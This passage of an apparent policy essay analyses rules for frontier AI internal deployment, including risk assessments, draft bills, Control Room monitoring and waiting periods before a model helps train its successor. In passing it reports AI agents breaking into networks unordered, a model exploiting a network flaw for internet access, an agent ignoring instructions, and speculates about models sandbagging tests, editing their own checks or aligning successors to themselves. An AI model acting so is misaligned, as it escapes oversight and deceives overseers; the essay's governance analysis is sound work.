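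Even if a developer keeps a model in house, other models will have similar abilities before long. OpenAI expects that many other developers' models, including open-source ones, will soon have capabilities comparable to those behind the Hugging Face break-in. A limit on release can therefore give defenders time to prepare, but only if someone uses that time and rival developers face similar limits.

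### Safety and defensive work that needs an in-house model

A strict limit on internal use would also hinder safety work that can be done only with the dangerous model. After pausing its long-running model, OpenAI built new tests from the failures it had seen. It trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks and built a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions, whereas earlier controls had judged each action separately. When the company replayed some of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the following weeks.

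OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can predict everything a model will do, so developers should start with limited, monitored use and be ready to stop. This is a reasonable argument for allowing some internal deployment, though it is also convenient for a company that wants to use its newest model. It gives little support for wide access on the first day. The approach worked in this case because few people had access to the model and the company monitored its use.

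Defenders can use an over-threshold model to find weaknesses before attackers do. OpenAI now uses its models to test the barriers around its own research systems. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave Mythos to companies including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase for security work. But Glasswing is a restricted release, so a law that forbade all outside access would keep the model from most defenders as well as from malicious customers. The developer could still use it to secure its own systems, while a company like Hugging Face would have to use weaker tools.

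### The risks compared by type of harm

In the table, the same model is either used only in house or also sold to the public. "Release" means a hosted release unless otherwise noted.

| Type of harm | In house | After release | Which is the greater risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber or biological attack by a malicious user | Few users, whom the company knows, but often no refusals | A very large number of users, mostly anonymous, with public safeguards | Release, unless the public safeguards stop almost everyone. Published weights make the difference much larger. |
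| Break-ins that nobody ordered | Several in 2026, mainly in tests without production safeguards | Many more copies at work, with safeguards in place | Depends on the model's autonomy and on internal safeguards. |
| Loss of control through AI research | The model may alter training code and monitoring | Customers can't give the model access to the developer's training systems | Internal use. The size of the risk depends on both autonomy and safeguards. |
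| Concentration of power | Only insiders have the best model | Outsiders share some of the benefit | Internal use. A limit on release adds to the risk. |
| Theft or copying | A thief gets the complete weights | The same weights remain exposed, and customers can try to imitate the model | Similar for a hosted release. Publication gives the weights to everyone. |
| Misuse by staff | Employees may have an unrestricted version and high-level permissions | The same employees are still there | Internal use. The size of the risk depends on internal safeguards. |

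Autonomy changes how internal use compares with release, because an autonomous model can cause harm without a malicious person. The main danger of a model that can only answer questions is what people do with the answers, so the risk depends mostly on how many people use it and who they are. If a model can work for days and look for ways around obstacles, the risk depends more on how long it runs, what it can access and who can stop it. Such a model, used in-house with access to the training code, is therefore a serious risk even if every employee is honest.

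Released models can be autonomous too, and there are far more copies of them. If production safeguards make break-ins roughly 100 times rarer, as in OpenAI's test, customers would have to run the model about 100 times as much on comparable tasks to cause the same number. Customers may well run a popular model that much in total, but few of them give it hacking exercises that may have no solution, and OpenAI traced much of the trouble at Hugging Face to tasks of that kind. Of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board during the break-in, 93% had never been solved by any OpenAI model. The hundredfold figure also comes from a single type of test and may not hold for ordinary work.

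Better internal safeguards would reduce several of the risks in the table. OpenAI now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). For the most severe alerts, the company expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If these measures work as described, a break-in that nobody ordered is less likely to come from inside OpenAI than it was in July. The measures do much less to prevent the concentration of power, because the people who run the monitoring may be the ones who need to be monitored.

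In the opening case, the ban on release addresses the risk that was greatest when models mostly answered questions. It does not affect whether the model can reach the internet while it works overnight, or whether anyone will notice before morning if it does.

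## Rules that would apply before a model is used internally

A rule could affect the overnight work in the opening case only if it took effect before the engineers first gave the model that work. The mildest proposals would require the company to write down the risks but let it decide whether to use the model. The strictest would settle that decision in advance by statute, with prison as a penalty.

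### Assessing and recording the risk

Amodei set out five principles for legislation in his essay of 30 November. The first would require companies to assess a frontier model's risks when they start training it, when they start using it internally, and when they release it. Companies would also have to make serious incidents public, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). SB 53 also covers internal use, but lets each company decide when to assess it.

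Stix and colleagues had already proposed that companies write a system card before they deploy a model internally. The card would describe the model's capabilities, test results and safety measures, and companies would share it with cleared staff and relevant government agencies. They also suggested that a government could offer companies access to energy and better security in return for this information.

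In both proposals, the company assesses itself. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports independent audits of the reports but doubts that anyone could specify a report that would be hard for an unwilling company to game. A bad result also has no automatic consequence. The company in the opening case could report that its model breaks into well-defended networks and start the model again that evening.

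The record might still be used against the company later. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every AI rule. A company that had ignored its own written warning would struggle to show that it had taken reasonable care.

### Testing before internal deployment

Stix and colleagues also want companies to test a model before staff use it. The tests would look for scheming and check whether the company's controls would hold if the model schemed. A usage policy would then set out who may use the model and under what conditions, with access tiered by need and possibly by security clearance. A dedicated team and an oversight board would supervise these decisions. Stix and colleagues reviewed industries that handle dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides, and found recurring limits on internal access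 and use.

Under Amodei's second principle, government agencies or third parties licensed by the government would test and audit models. If a model posed a risk that society should not accept, the authorities could block its release or stop the company from training it or using it internally. They would have to follow a clear procedure, but the principle does not define unacceptable risk numerically.

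A draft bill that Anthropic showed to congressional offices in October includes rules that would apply before a model is used internally. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, citing Politico, reports that independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess each laboratory and its frontier models. The laboratory could pay the evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators who found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model.

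Under the draft, the government could block a model's release or use only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. The threshold is taken from California's SB 53, where it only triggers duties to assess and report.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the company's draft bill would let a court halt a laboratory's internal use of a dangerous model. thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, calls this a big improvement on earlier proposals but rejects the procedure. He wants the government to suspend the model first and argue about it afterwards, because some mistakes with frontier models may be irreversible. He adds that the government's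 only source of information inside the laboratory would probably be an evaluator the laboratory had chosen.

The draft would probably not stop the work in the opening case. The model's ability falls under the cyberattack category, but Commerce would have to persuade a judge that a billion-dollar attack was imminent while honest engineers were using the model to design its successor. Because evaluations would be periodic, staff might also have used the model for some time before an evaluator examined it. Cimino says the draft would require the developer to report a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. To suspend the model, Commerce would still have to show that a catastrophe was likely to follow soon.

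### Where the draft bill and the later principles differ

Amodei's principles, which appeared six weeks after Politico reported on the draft, would give the government more power than the draft would. Officials would not have to show an imminent catastrophe, as they would under the draft. They could also block training, whereas the draft, as CNA describes it, lets a judge suspend a model's release or use. The draft explicitly bars every other federal department, agency and officer from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use.

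According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, the draft would override state and local rules on risk disclosure, third-party audits and incident reporting. That could end Illinois's requirement for annual audits, which is due to start in 2028. In November, by contrast, Amodei wanted federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas.

The draft does not include automated research among its grounds for blocking a model. Anthropic's June framework had covered it as a fourth risk area because it could accelerate the other three, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Under the draft, a judge would have no grounds to block a model that was rapidly designing its successor unless that work threatened one of the listed disasters. The November principles address automated research separately, with a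 waiting period before a new model may help build the next one.

Cimino said that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted, and that ideas about slowing development were too new to have been written into legislation. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was unconvinced. Common Dreams (2026) quotes him as saying that the draft, the only federal bill Anthropic had supported, did not attempt any of the sensible things in Amodei's essay. This is an overstatement, since the draft provides for independent evaluation and lets a court halt internal use. But Bullock also proposes a fair test, which is that someone should write the stronger bill and Anthropic should say publicly whether it supports it.

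### Approval and safety cases

A stricter rule would forbid internal deployment until someone had approved it. To get approval, the company would normally have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a given use of the model is acceptably safe. This would put the burden of proof on the company, whereas Anthropic's draft lets engineers keep using the model until the government shows that it is dangerous.

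Amodei's fifth principle comes close to a rule that would apply before internal use. It would set safety and security standards that depend on a model's abilities, and let the authorities block the training or deployment of a model that fell short. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describes the aim as tying the pace of development to progress in protection. Officials would still have to intervene, but it is much easier to prove that a model missed a standard than that a catastrophe is imminent.

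OpenAI made a similar proposal on the same day in *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, the main question would be how well people can monitor the model. As InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out, the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. It is also unclear who would decide whether a developer's safeguards are sufficient.

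OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. For a text of *N* tokens (words or pieces of words),

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to token *i* before seeing it. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better predictor has a lower figure. This measure would suit a rule on internal use, because a company can calculate it by having the model score existing text, without giving it tools or a task. It could therefore find that a checkpoint had crossed the threshold before anyone put it to work.

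OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. A regulator would need a common text and method for measuring perplexity, as well as tests of what the model can do when it reasons and acts.

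### Forbidding the model or its use

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. Common Dreams reports that it would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations are in place. Developers who ignored the rules could face 20 years in prison, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). A ban on the system itself would apply whether or not the company released it. The model in the opening case might fall outside the permanent ban, because skill at breaking into networks does not make it superhuman in general, but the pause could have stopped its training.

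A court could impose a narrower ban. According to thezvi, eight states suing OpenAI have asked for an order against further testing of advanced models until adequate safeguards exist. They also want to stop OpenAI from creating models capable of recursive self-improvement until it can ensure that such models are aligned. OpenAI partly agrees. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes the company as saying that "we should not pursue" fully autonomous self-improvement until it is safe. But under that policy, OpenAI itself could decide when it was safe.

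| Rule | Trigger | Who decides | Evidence | If the model falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment (Amodei's first principle) | Start of training or internal use | The company | Its own assessment | Nothing automatic, but the record may count in a later lawsuit |
| Internal testing (Stix and colleagues) | Planned internal use | The company, supervised by a board and a team | Tests for scheming and control | Safeguards and limits on access |
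| Evaluation with a court order (draft bill) | Periodic evaluation | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Imminent catastrophic risk | Suspension of release or use |
| Required safeguards (Amodei's fifth principle) | A set level of ability | The authorities | Whether safeguards meet the standard for that level | The authorities may block training or deployment |
| Ban (Sanders and Casar) | Abilities beyond those of humans | Congress, in advance | That the system is superintelligent | Prison for developers who break the ban |

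### What OpenAI and Anthropic already do

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a voluntary form of staged approval. It divides the work into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI doesn't yet trust the model's alignment, so it relies heavily on isolation. It trains frontier models without live internet access, and teams of its strongest models regularly try to break out of the research systems.

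After the first review, employees can give the model more access to the internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. That review is a real check before internal use, but OpenAI judges its own evidence. Its decisions "may be reviewed" with a group of company leaders and may be overseen by a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

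OpenAI also requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model works as an agent. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, the system that enforces this. Whenever a job needs output from a model, the software checks whether the job still has permission to run. Staff or an automated monitor can withdraw that permission, and the output stops within 35 seconds.

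OpenAI has paused work twice since July. In August, it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for deployment, and it let some research jobs restart only after assessing each one, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). On 20 September, a research model in training exploited a faulty network setting to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

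Anthropic relies more on general policy and case-by-case decisions. It rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company now issues a risk report every three to six months and keeps a public roadmap of its safety plans, and the chief executive and the board are among those who can veto big advances in capability. But Anthropic can change the policy at any time, and thezvi calls it "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". The policy advocate Nathan Calvin complains that Anthropic abandoned its earlier commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about the risks.

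Even so, Anthropic slowed down in the autumn. It postponed an internal deployment, which is the kind of restriction missing from the law in the opening case. It also delayed pre-training for at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the next model's alignment and protect its weights. Mynavi News reports that small-scale research continued during the delay, and Anthropic says it will wait longer if it is not satisfied in January. InfoCom adds that, according to Amodei, no security incident caused the delay.

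### What an outsider could enforce

In *Same Song, New Ticker*, the software blog Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that only Anthropic decides when its preparations are good enough. But the company had also disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Investors could therefore challenge an untrue account of the delay, though they could not use the prospectus to make Anthropic delay its next model.

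SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published framework, but both companies have written separate documents for their legal duties, so the law may not make their voluntary policies enforceable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the company's voluntary Preparedness Framework may go beyond legal requirements and define catastrophic risk differently. According to Calvin, whose criticisms appear in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, Anthropic's legal framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment. If he is right, Anthropic could ignore its Responsible Scaling Policy in its internal work without breaking the framework that California can enforce.

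The same problem affects OpenAI's strongest written rule on internal use. Its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches a "Critical" capability threshold, "irrespective of deployment plans". OpenAI's leaders can approve or reject the safeguards its advisers recommend. In August 2026 the company said it would rewrite this framework, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

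Lawsuits could produce firmer obligations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general described as 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". If a court ordered OpenAI to complete a safety review before each internal deployment, the company could no longer drop the review by changing its policy. For now, outsiders can make the companies disclose accurately and keep the promises in their legal frameworks, but they can't directly enforce OpenAI's staged reviews or Anthropic's delays.

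### Separating testing from productive work

The order sought by the eight states shows why a rule on internal use has to exempt testing. If OpenAI needed adequate safeguards before it could test a new advanced model, it could try them on older models but could not show that they worked on the new one.

An exemption for testing would leave out the setting in which most of the break-ins of 2026 happened. A sensible law would therefore exempt testing from approval but still require containment. United States aviation rules work similarly. An aircraft without full certification can fly under an experimental certificate, which restricts how its owner may use it.

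Defining what counts as a test is harder. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period distinguishes uses by purpose, barring research meant to make future models more capable but allowing safety work. Tech Trenches objects that the company decides which work belongs in each category. OpenAI's stages depend more on where the model runs and whether employees use it for practical work. A third approach would count a run as a test only if the company uses the output solely to judge the model or its safeguards. Three tasks show how these definitions can conflict.

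Suppose testers find a bug in the software that scores the model's cyberattack exercises, and they ask the model to fix it. The law should treat the fix as work rather than testing because, although its purpose is to support testing, it becomes part of the company's working software. A model that edits its own tests could make them easier, by accident or on purpose, and so affect whether the company finds that it exceeds the threshold. A person or an already approved model should fix the bug instead. If testers only want to know whether the new model can fix such bugs, they can give it a copy of the code and discard the result.

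Testers might measure the model's ability to do AI research by asking it to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, as OpenAI did in the evaluation that ended up on GitHub. If the model finds a better method, the engineers may want to use it in their next training run. The law could treat the experiment as a test but require approval before anyone adopts the method. This rule is right in principle but hard to enforce, because researchers cannot forget the method and an auditor may be unable to prove where it came from. Testers could instead use problems that people have already solved, but these would show less about whether the model can discover anything new.

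In the third task, a model in a sandbox finds a security hole in the company's training systems. If using its answer counts as productive work, engineers would have to leave the hole open until someone approved the model. To avoid that absurd result, the law could let them check the finding and repair the hole themselves, while keeping the model away from the live system. A law could also copy one of Anthropic's precautions. During the waiting period, only models that the company has already confirmed are safe to use internally may work on security and safety research.

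A workable exemption would therefore require that staff use the output only to assess the model or repair a safeguard, and that a person check the output before it changes any live system. The second condition alone would exempt far too much, because engineers also review code that a model writes for ordinary products.

### Objections to rules before internal use

Rules on internal use could slow the safety research they are meant to support. When OpenAI tightened security in August, a significant number of its research jobs had to wait for safer computing environments. OpenAI limited the delay to safety and alignment work by moving it to the new environments first. The company estimates that its expanded monitoring adds 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from the teams that train and run its models,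 and was transferring more than 100 others. A delay required by law would not add staff to safety work if a company left its employees in their existing roles.

Others doubt that officials could judge the evidence. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He objects that Amodei says a great deal about aligning AI without addressing how to align the officials who could shut it down. Licensed third parties could supply the technical skill but would not make the officials more accountable.

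The risk of abuse may justify some of the limits on government power in Anthropic's draft. In a comment quoted in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, Bullock notes that the draft gives the government weaker shutdown and rulemaking powers than the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill. He accepts that a president hostile to one company could easily misuse such powers. But the government can already disrupt a company without a dedicated law. In June, export restrictions led Anthropic to halt access to two of its models for nearly three weeks, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. A formal power with prompt court review might be harder to abuse than improvised measures like these.

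Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project think that even skilled and honest officials would fail, because nobody knows how to determine reliably what dangers a model may pose. Common Dreams reports their argument that official review would therefore let companies continue dangerous work "with a stamp of approval". Officials could at least judge a company's procedures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), for example, assesses 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. But a company could follow excellent procedures and still miss a danger for which no good test exists. This is a strong reason not to treat approval as proof of safety, but a weaker reason to require no tests, since tests still reveal some dangerous abilities.

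Le Pogam also fears that laboratories with large legal teams would write the rules aimed at them and shut out newcomers. The concern is reasonable when one of those companies drafts the bill, though the size thresholds in Anthropic's June framework would exempt a small start-up until it approached the frontier. Without common rules, the more cautious large companies are at a disadvantage. OpenAI says its September pause had "a real competitive cost" and that it did not know whether other laboratories had comparable standards. Meanwhile, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

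Casar and Sanders think slowing down is not enough. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI says nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. But thezvi finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks safe development is possible or how he would discover he was wrong.

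A ban on superintelligence would still face the testing problem, because someone would have to decide whether a system surpassed human abilities, and that could mean running the system the law forbids. A pause on all training above a fixed amount of computing power would avoid this problem, but it would stop harmless models as well as dangerous ones.

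## Waiting periods before a new model may help build the next

A waiting period postpones the use of a new model to help improve later models. If the company in the opening case had to observe one, its engineers could not leave the model working overnight on its successor until the period ended. Meanwhile, they could still use it to write code for other purposes and use older models to continue the research.

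Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Control rods absorb neutrons to keep a chain reaction from running away. The wait is meant to restrain recursive self-improvement in a similar way, by giving people time to study a new model before it helps build the next one.

### Four versions of the rule

Anthropic is trying out the shortest wait on itself. According to CNA, for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at developing future models. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Amodei calls the rule an experiment, and Anthropic may lengthen the period.

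Amodei's proposed law would make every frontier developer wait longer than 14 days. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile but detailed opinion column, puts the initial wait at "perhaps 60 to 90 days", which a government agency could extend substantially. The wait would apply to a "significantly more capable" frontier model, probably with narrow exceptions for alignment, security and safety work. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* links the gap between 14 days and Amodei's recommendation to pressure from investors.

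The waiting period in Anna Wang's proposal of 11 November 2026 starts at 10 days and rises to 90. The wait begins when the developer files a checkpoint's hash with an auditor. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula, such as SHA-256, computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single number in the file gives a different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from its hash, or to make a second file with the same hash.

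The developer can therefore put a checkpoint on record without showing anyone the weights. If the auditor later computes the hash of the model engineers are running and it matches the filed one, that exact file must have existed on the filing date. The match does not show when training ended, what the model can do, or whether the company has other checkpoints it never filed.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a much longer wait. Companies could not use a model to conduct or assist AI research until perhaps nine months after it finished training. Ideally, the group would exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop these exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to game.

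| Version | Length | Start of the clock | Use that has to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trial | 14 days | End of training | Research to improve future models, except alignment, security and safety work |
| Amodei's proposed law | 60 to 90 days at first | Probably the end of training, as in the trial | Improving future frontier models, with narrow exceptions for the same kinds of work |
| Wang's proposal | 10 days, rising to 90 | Filing of the checkpoint's hash | Helping to build later models |
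| AI Futures Project | About nine months | End of training | All AI research, ideally except testing, safety research and monitoring |

Fourteen days, only ten of them business days, is short for a thorough examination. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, points out that the EU's Code of Practice considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. METR had access to OpenAI's GPT-5 for four weeks before its release and spent three of them on active evaluation. A 60-day wait contains about 43 business days, enough for evaluators to finish their tests and for the company to fix a fault and test again. In Anthropic's defence, Amodei says that even a limited delay stops a new model from being used immediately to help build the next generation, The Straits Times reports.

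The AI Futures Project also intends a nine-month wait to delay the point at which a model can sabotage AI research or align its successor to itself. It expects that with the wait, companies would usually release a model to the public before using it for their own research, the reverse of today's order.

AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* explains why that order might be safer. Once a misaligned model has fully automated AI research inside the company, a safety check when its successor is released may come too late. The essay tentatively recommends against delaying public release unless the company also slows development and internal use. The law in the opening case delays release without slowing the other two. If lawmakers added a nine-month wait to it, the company could neither sell the model nor use it to build a better one, and would have much less reason to train it.

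### What a wait costs

The delay depends on how much better the new model is at research than the old one. Suppose the next generation needs *R* units of research and the company would complete one unit a day without AI. With the old model it completes *s*₁ units a day, and with the new one *s*₂. With no wait, the research takes *R*/*s*₂ days.

During a wait of *W* days, the company completes *s*₁*W* units with the old model. It then finishes the rest with the new one, so the total time is

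*W* + (*R* − *s*₁*W*)/*s*₂ = *R*/*s*₂ + *W*(1 − *s*₁/*s*₂).

The last term is the delay. The formula holds as long as the old model doesn't finish the work during the wait. The speeds in this table are illustrative, not measured.

| Speed with the old model and the new one | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 2 | 3.5 days lost | 15 days lost | 22.5 days lost |
| 2 and 10 | 11.2 days lost | 48 days lost | 72 days lost |

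The difference is larger as a proportion of the time the research takes. If *R* is 360, research at a speed of 2 takes 180 days, and a 90-day wait extends it to 202.5 days, or by an eighth. At a speed of 10 it takes 36 days, and the same wait extends it to 108 days, three times as long. A waiting period therefore slows research only slightly when successive models are close in ability, and most when each model is a large advance.

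The AI Futures Project reaches a similar conclusion from its own modelling. It suggests that people who doubt AI research will accelerate rapidly might accept the rule, because they should expect it to have little effect.

METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, which suggests that the first row is closer to present conditions. But Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a much larger advance soon. They forecast that in 2027 AI will probably become good enough that a company would choose automated researchers alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* suggests that software progress might become ten times faster once AI can fully automate AI research.

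The same presentation lists obstacles that the formula ignores, though it treats none of them as decisive. One is that after the research is finished, the company still has to train the next model, which may take months however good its AI researchers are. The wait then lengthens the whole cycle by a smaller proportion. It might cause almost no delay if it fell while the next model was already in pre-training and the new model had little to contribute. Compute-heavy experiments have a similar effect if they have to wait for chips. Managers could also reduce the delay by starting with the tasks that suit the old model.

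However, the formula covers only one generation of models. If each model makes research faster, delaying one also delays the faster research it would have allowed, so delays can build up over several generations.

The formula also leaves out what the company does with the time. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that the amount of relevant safety effort matters more than the length of a slowdown. Two weeks in which a large team examines the new model could be worth more than three months in which everyone works on products.

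### Which checkpoint starts the clock

If a waiting period starts only when training ends, engineers can still use a checkpoint before then. Read literally, Anthropic's rule covers only the 14 days after training. The company probably does not mean to allow earlier use, but a law would have to forbid the use of any checkpoint for AI research until the wait is over.

Filing a hash establishes when the waiting period starts but not which later versions the filing covers. Suppose a company files a checkpoint on 1 March and continues to train the model. By the time a 90-day waiting period ends on 30 May, the latest version is far more capable. If the law treats all checkpoints from one training run as the same model, engineers can use the latest version for research that day, although nobody has had time to study it. The European Commission treats everything from one pre-training run as one model,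 and copying that practice for a waiting period would have this effect.

The opposite rule, a new wait for every new hash, would be too strict. Any further training changes the weights and therefore the hash, even if the company is only correcting a fault. Staff might put off a safety fix to avoid another 90-day wait, or keep using a version they knew was faulty.

A better rule would restart the clock only when a checkpoint is substantially more capable. Anthropic's trial and Amodei's proposed law both depend on a judgement of this kind, but a company could avoid restarting the clock by making many small updates. Ten successive improvements of 5% compound to 63%, though none looks significant alone. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each checkpoint with the last model that completed a wait rather than the version just before it.

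They would need a reliable measure of capability to do so. For its wider plan, the AI Futures Project suggests an index like Epoch's, with some private tests that companies can't prepare for. It warns that a company might train its models to underperform on tests of AI research. Auditors could check for this by training the model further on research tasks to bring out hidden ability, and by having AI systems search the company's research for signs that it trained models to underperform.

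Reinforcement learning raises another problem, because a model in training produces many of the attempts it learns from. A checkpoint may also write practice problems for a later checkpoint or grade its answers. A rule that counted all this as helping to build a future model would halt ordinary training, but one that counted none of it would let a company describe an entire new generation as a late checkpoint of the old one. Comparing capabilities would help here too, since a large enough improvement would start a new wait whatever the company called the result.

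### Safety exemptions and older models

An exemption for safety research lets a new model start on some of the company's research on the first day. The AI Futures Project expects regulators to find it very difficult to separate safety work from capabilities work. The company knows much more about its research than regulators do, and most projects will probably involve both. For example, OpenAI made its long-running model safer, and probably more useful, by training it to remember its instructions better.

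Tech Trenches compares Anthropic's rule to the written instructions that programmers give their coding agents. One of its author's agents ignored an instruction in capital letters and twice pushed code to a shared repository. Software that blocks a forbidden action would be more dependable. A system like OpenAI's Control Room could block research jobs from using the new model, but someone would still have to decide which jobs counted as safety research.

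The AI Futures Project's answer is to require companies to spend a minimum share of their computing power on published safety research, starting at about 5% and perhaps rising to 25%. One way to combine this with the nine-month rule would be to forbid companies from using the rest for safety research. A company that used the share reserved for published research to improve capabilities would pay the full cost and give its competitors the results.

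Publication could also make safety research less relevant to the models a company actually uses, because the company might keep its production code out of the experiments to avoid revealing it. The AI Futures Project would therefore let companies withhold some code, such as code that reveals a model's architecture, and let auditors approve other redactions as long as any gain in capabilities was published.

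A waiting period has little effect if the older models are already very good at AI research. Suppose the old model gives a speed of 10 and the new one 12, with *R* still at 360. The company would finish the research in 36 days with the old model alone, or 30 with the new one, so a 90-day wait delays it by six days. Leaving training time aside, it could complete the research for two further generations before the first new model was allowed to help. New models would then arrive faster than the 90 days evaluators have to study each one.

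To deal with this, the AI Futures Project mentions a fixed cap on the capability of any model used for AI research. Unlike a waiting period, which eventually lets every model through, the cap would apply however old the model was. The group thinks such a cap would be feasible within one country only if it were fairly high.

A waiting period also has a fixed length, regardless of what anyone discovers during it. If staff catch a model trying to align its successor to itself, they need to withdraw it, and waiting 90 days will not make it safer. Partly for this reason, the AI Futures Project would ultimately prefer a limit on each company's overall risk, enforced by independent assessors, provided that the assessors were competent and the government did not abuse the system. Under Amodei's plan, the authorities would have to use their separate power to block a model in such a case.

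Other developers could also get round the wait. AI Futures Notes points out that when a company releases a model, its rivals can use it for their own AI research or train their models on its answers. Anthropic's rule binds only Anthropic, so if it released a model on the third day, another laboratory could start using that model on the fourth to work on its own next model. A law would have to forbid every frontier developer from using the model this way, and the company selling it would have to help detect violations. Anthropic has begun trying to block the use of its models for frontier AI research.

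### Objections from industry and from supporters of a ban

Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was giving his own views, objected to restrictions on AI research automation shortly before Amodei's essay appeared. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), he distinguishes weak recursion, in which a technology helps people make better versions of it, as iron tools helped smiths make more iron, from strong recursion, in which the technology plans and builds its successor by itself. Ball supports laws that keep people in control of AI development but sees almost no evidence of strong recursion at Anthropic or OpenAI. He thinks the risks of weak recursion do not justify a ban, partly because developers rely on AI to monitor agents, improve security and study alignment.

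This is a good argument against banning the use of AI in AI research altogether. It is weaker against a wait of 14 or 90 days, during which the company can use all its older models for research and the new one for safety work. It is much stronger against a nine-month wait without exemptions, because safety researchers would have to study the newest models with the help of much older ones.

Hot Air suspects that Anthropic wants the law to hold back its competitors, and reproduces a social media post accusing the company of asking for a speed limit so that rivals have to wait for it to catch up. That would make sense if Anthropic were behind, since a trailing company would benefit more from a wait. But under the formula, the company whose new models improve its research most loses most from a wait, and METR's findings suggest that Anthropic would lose considerably.

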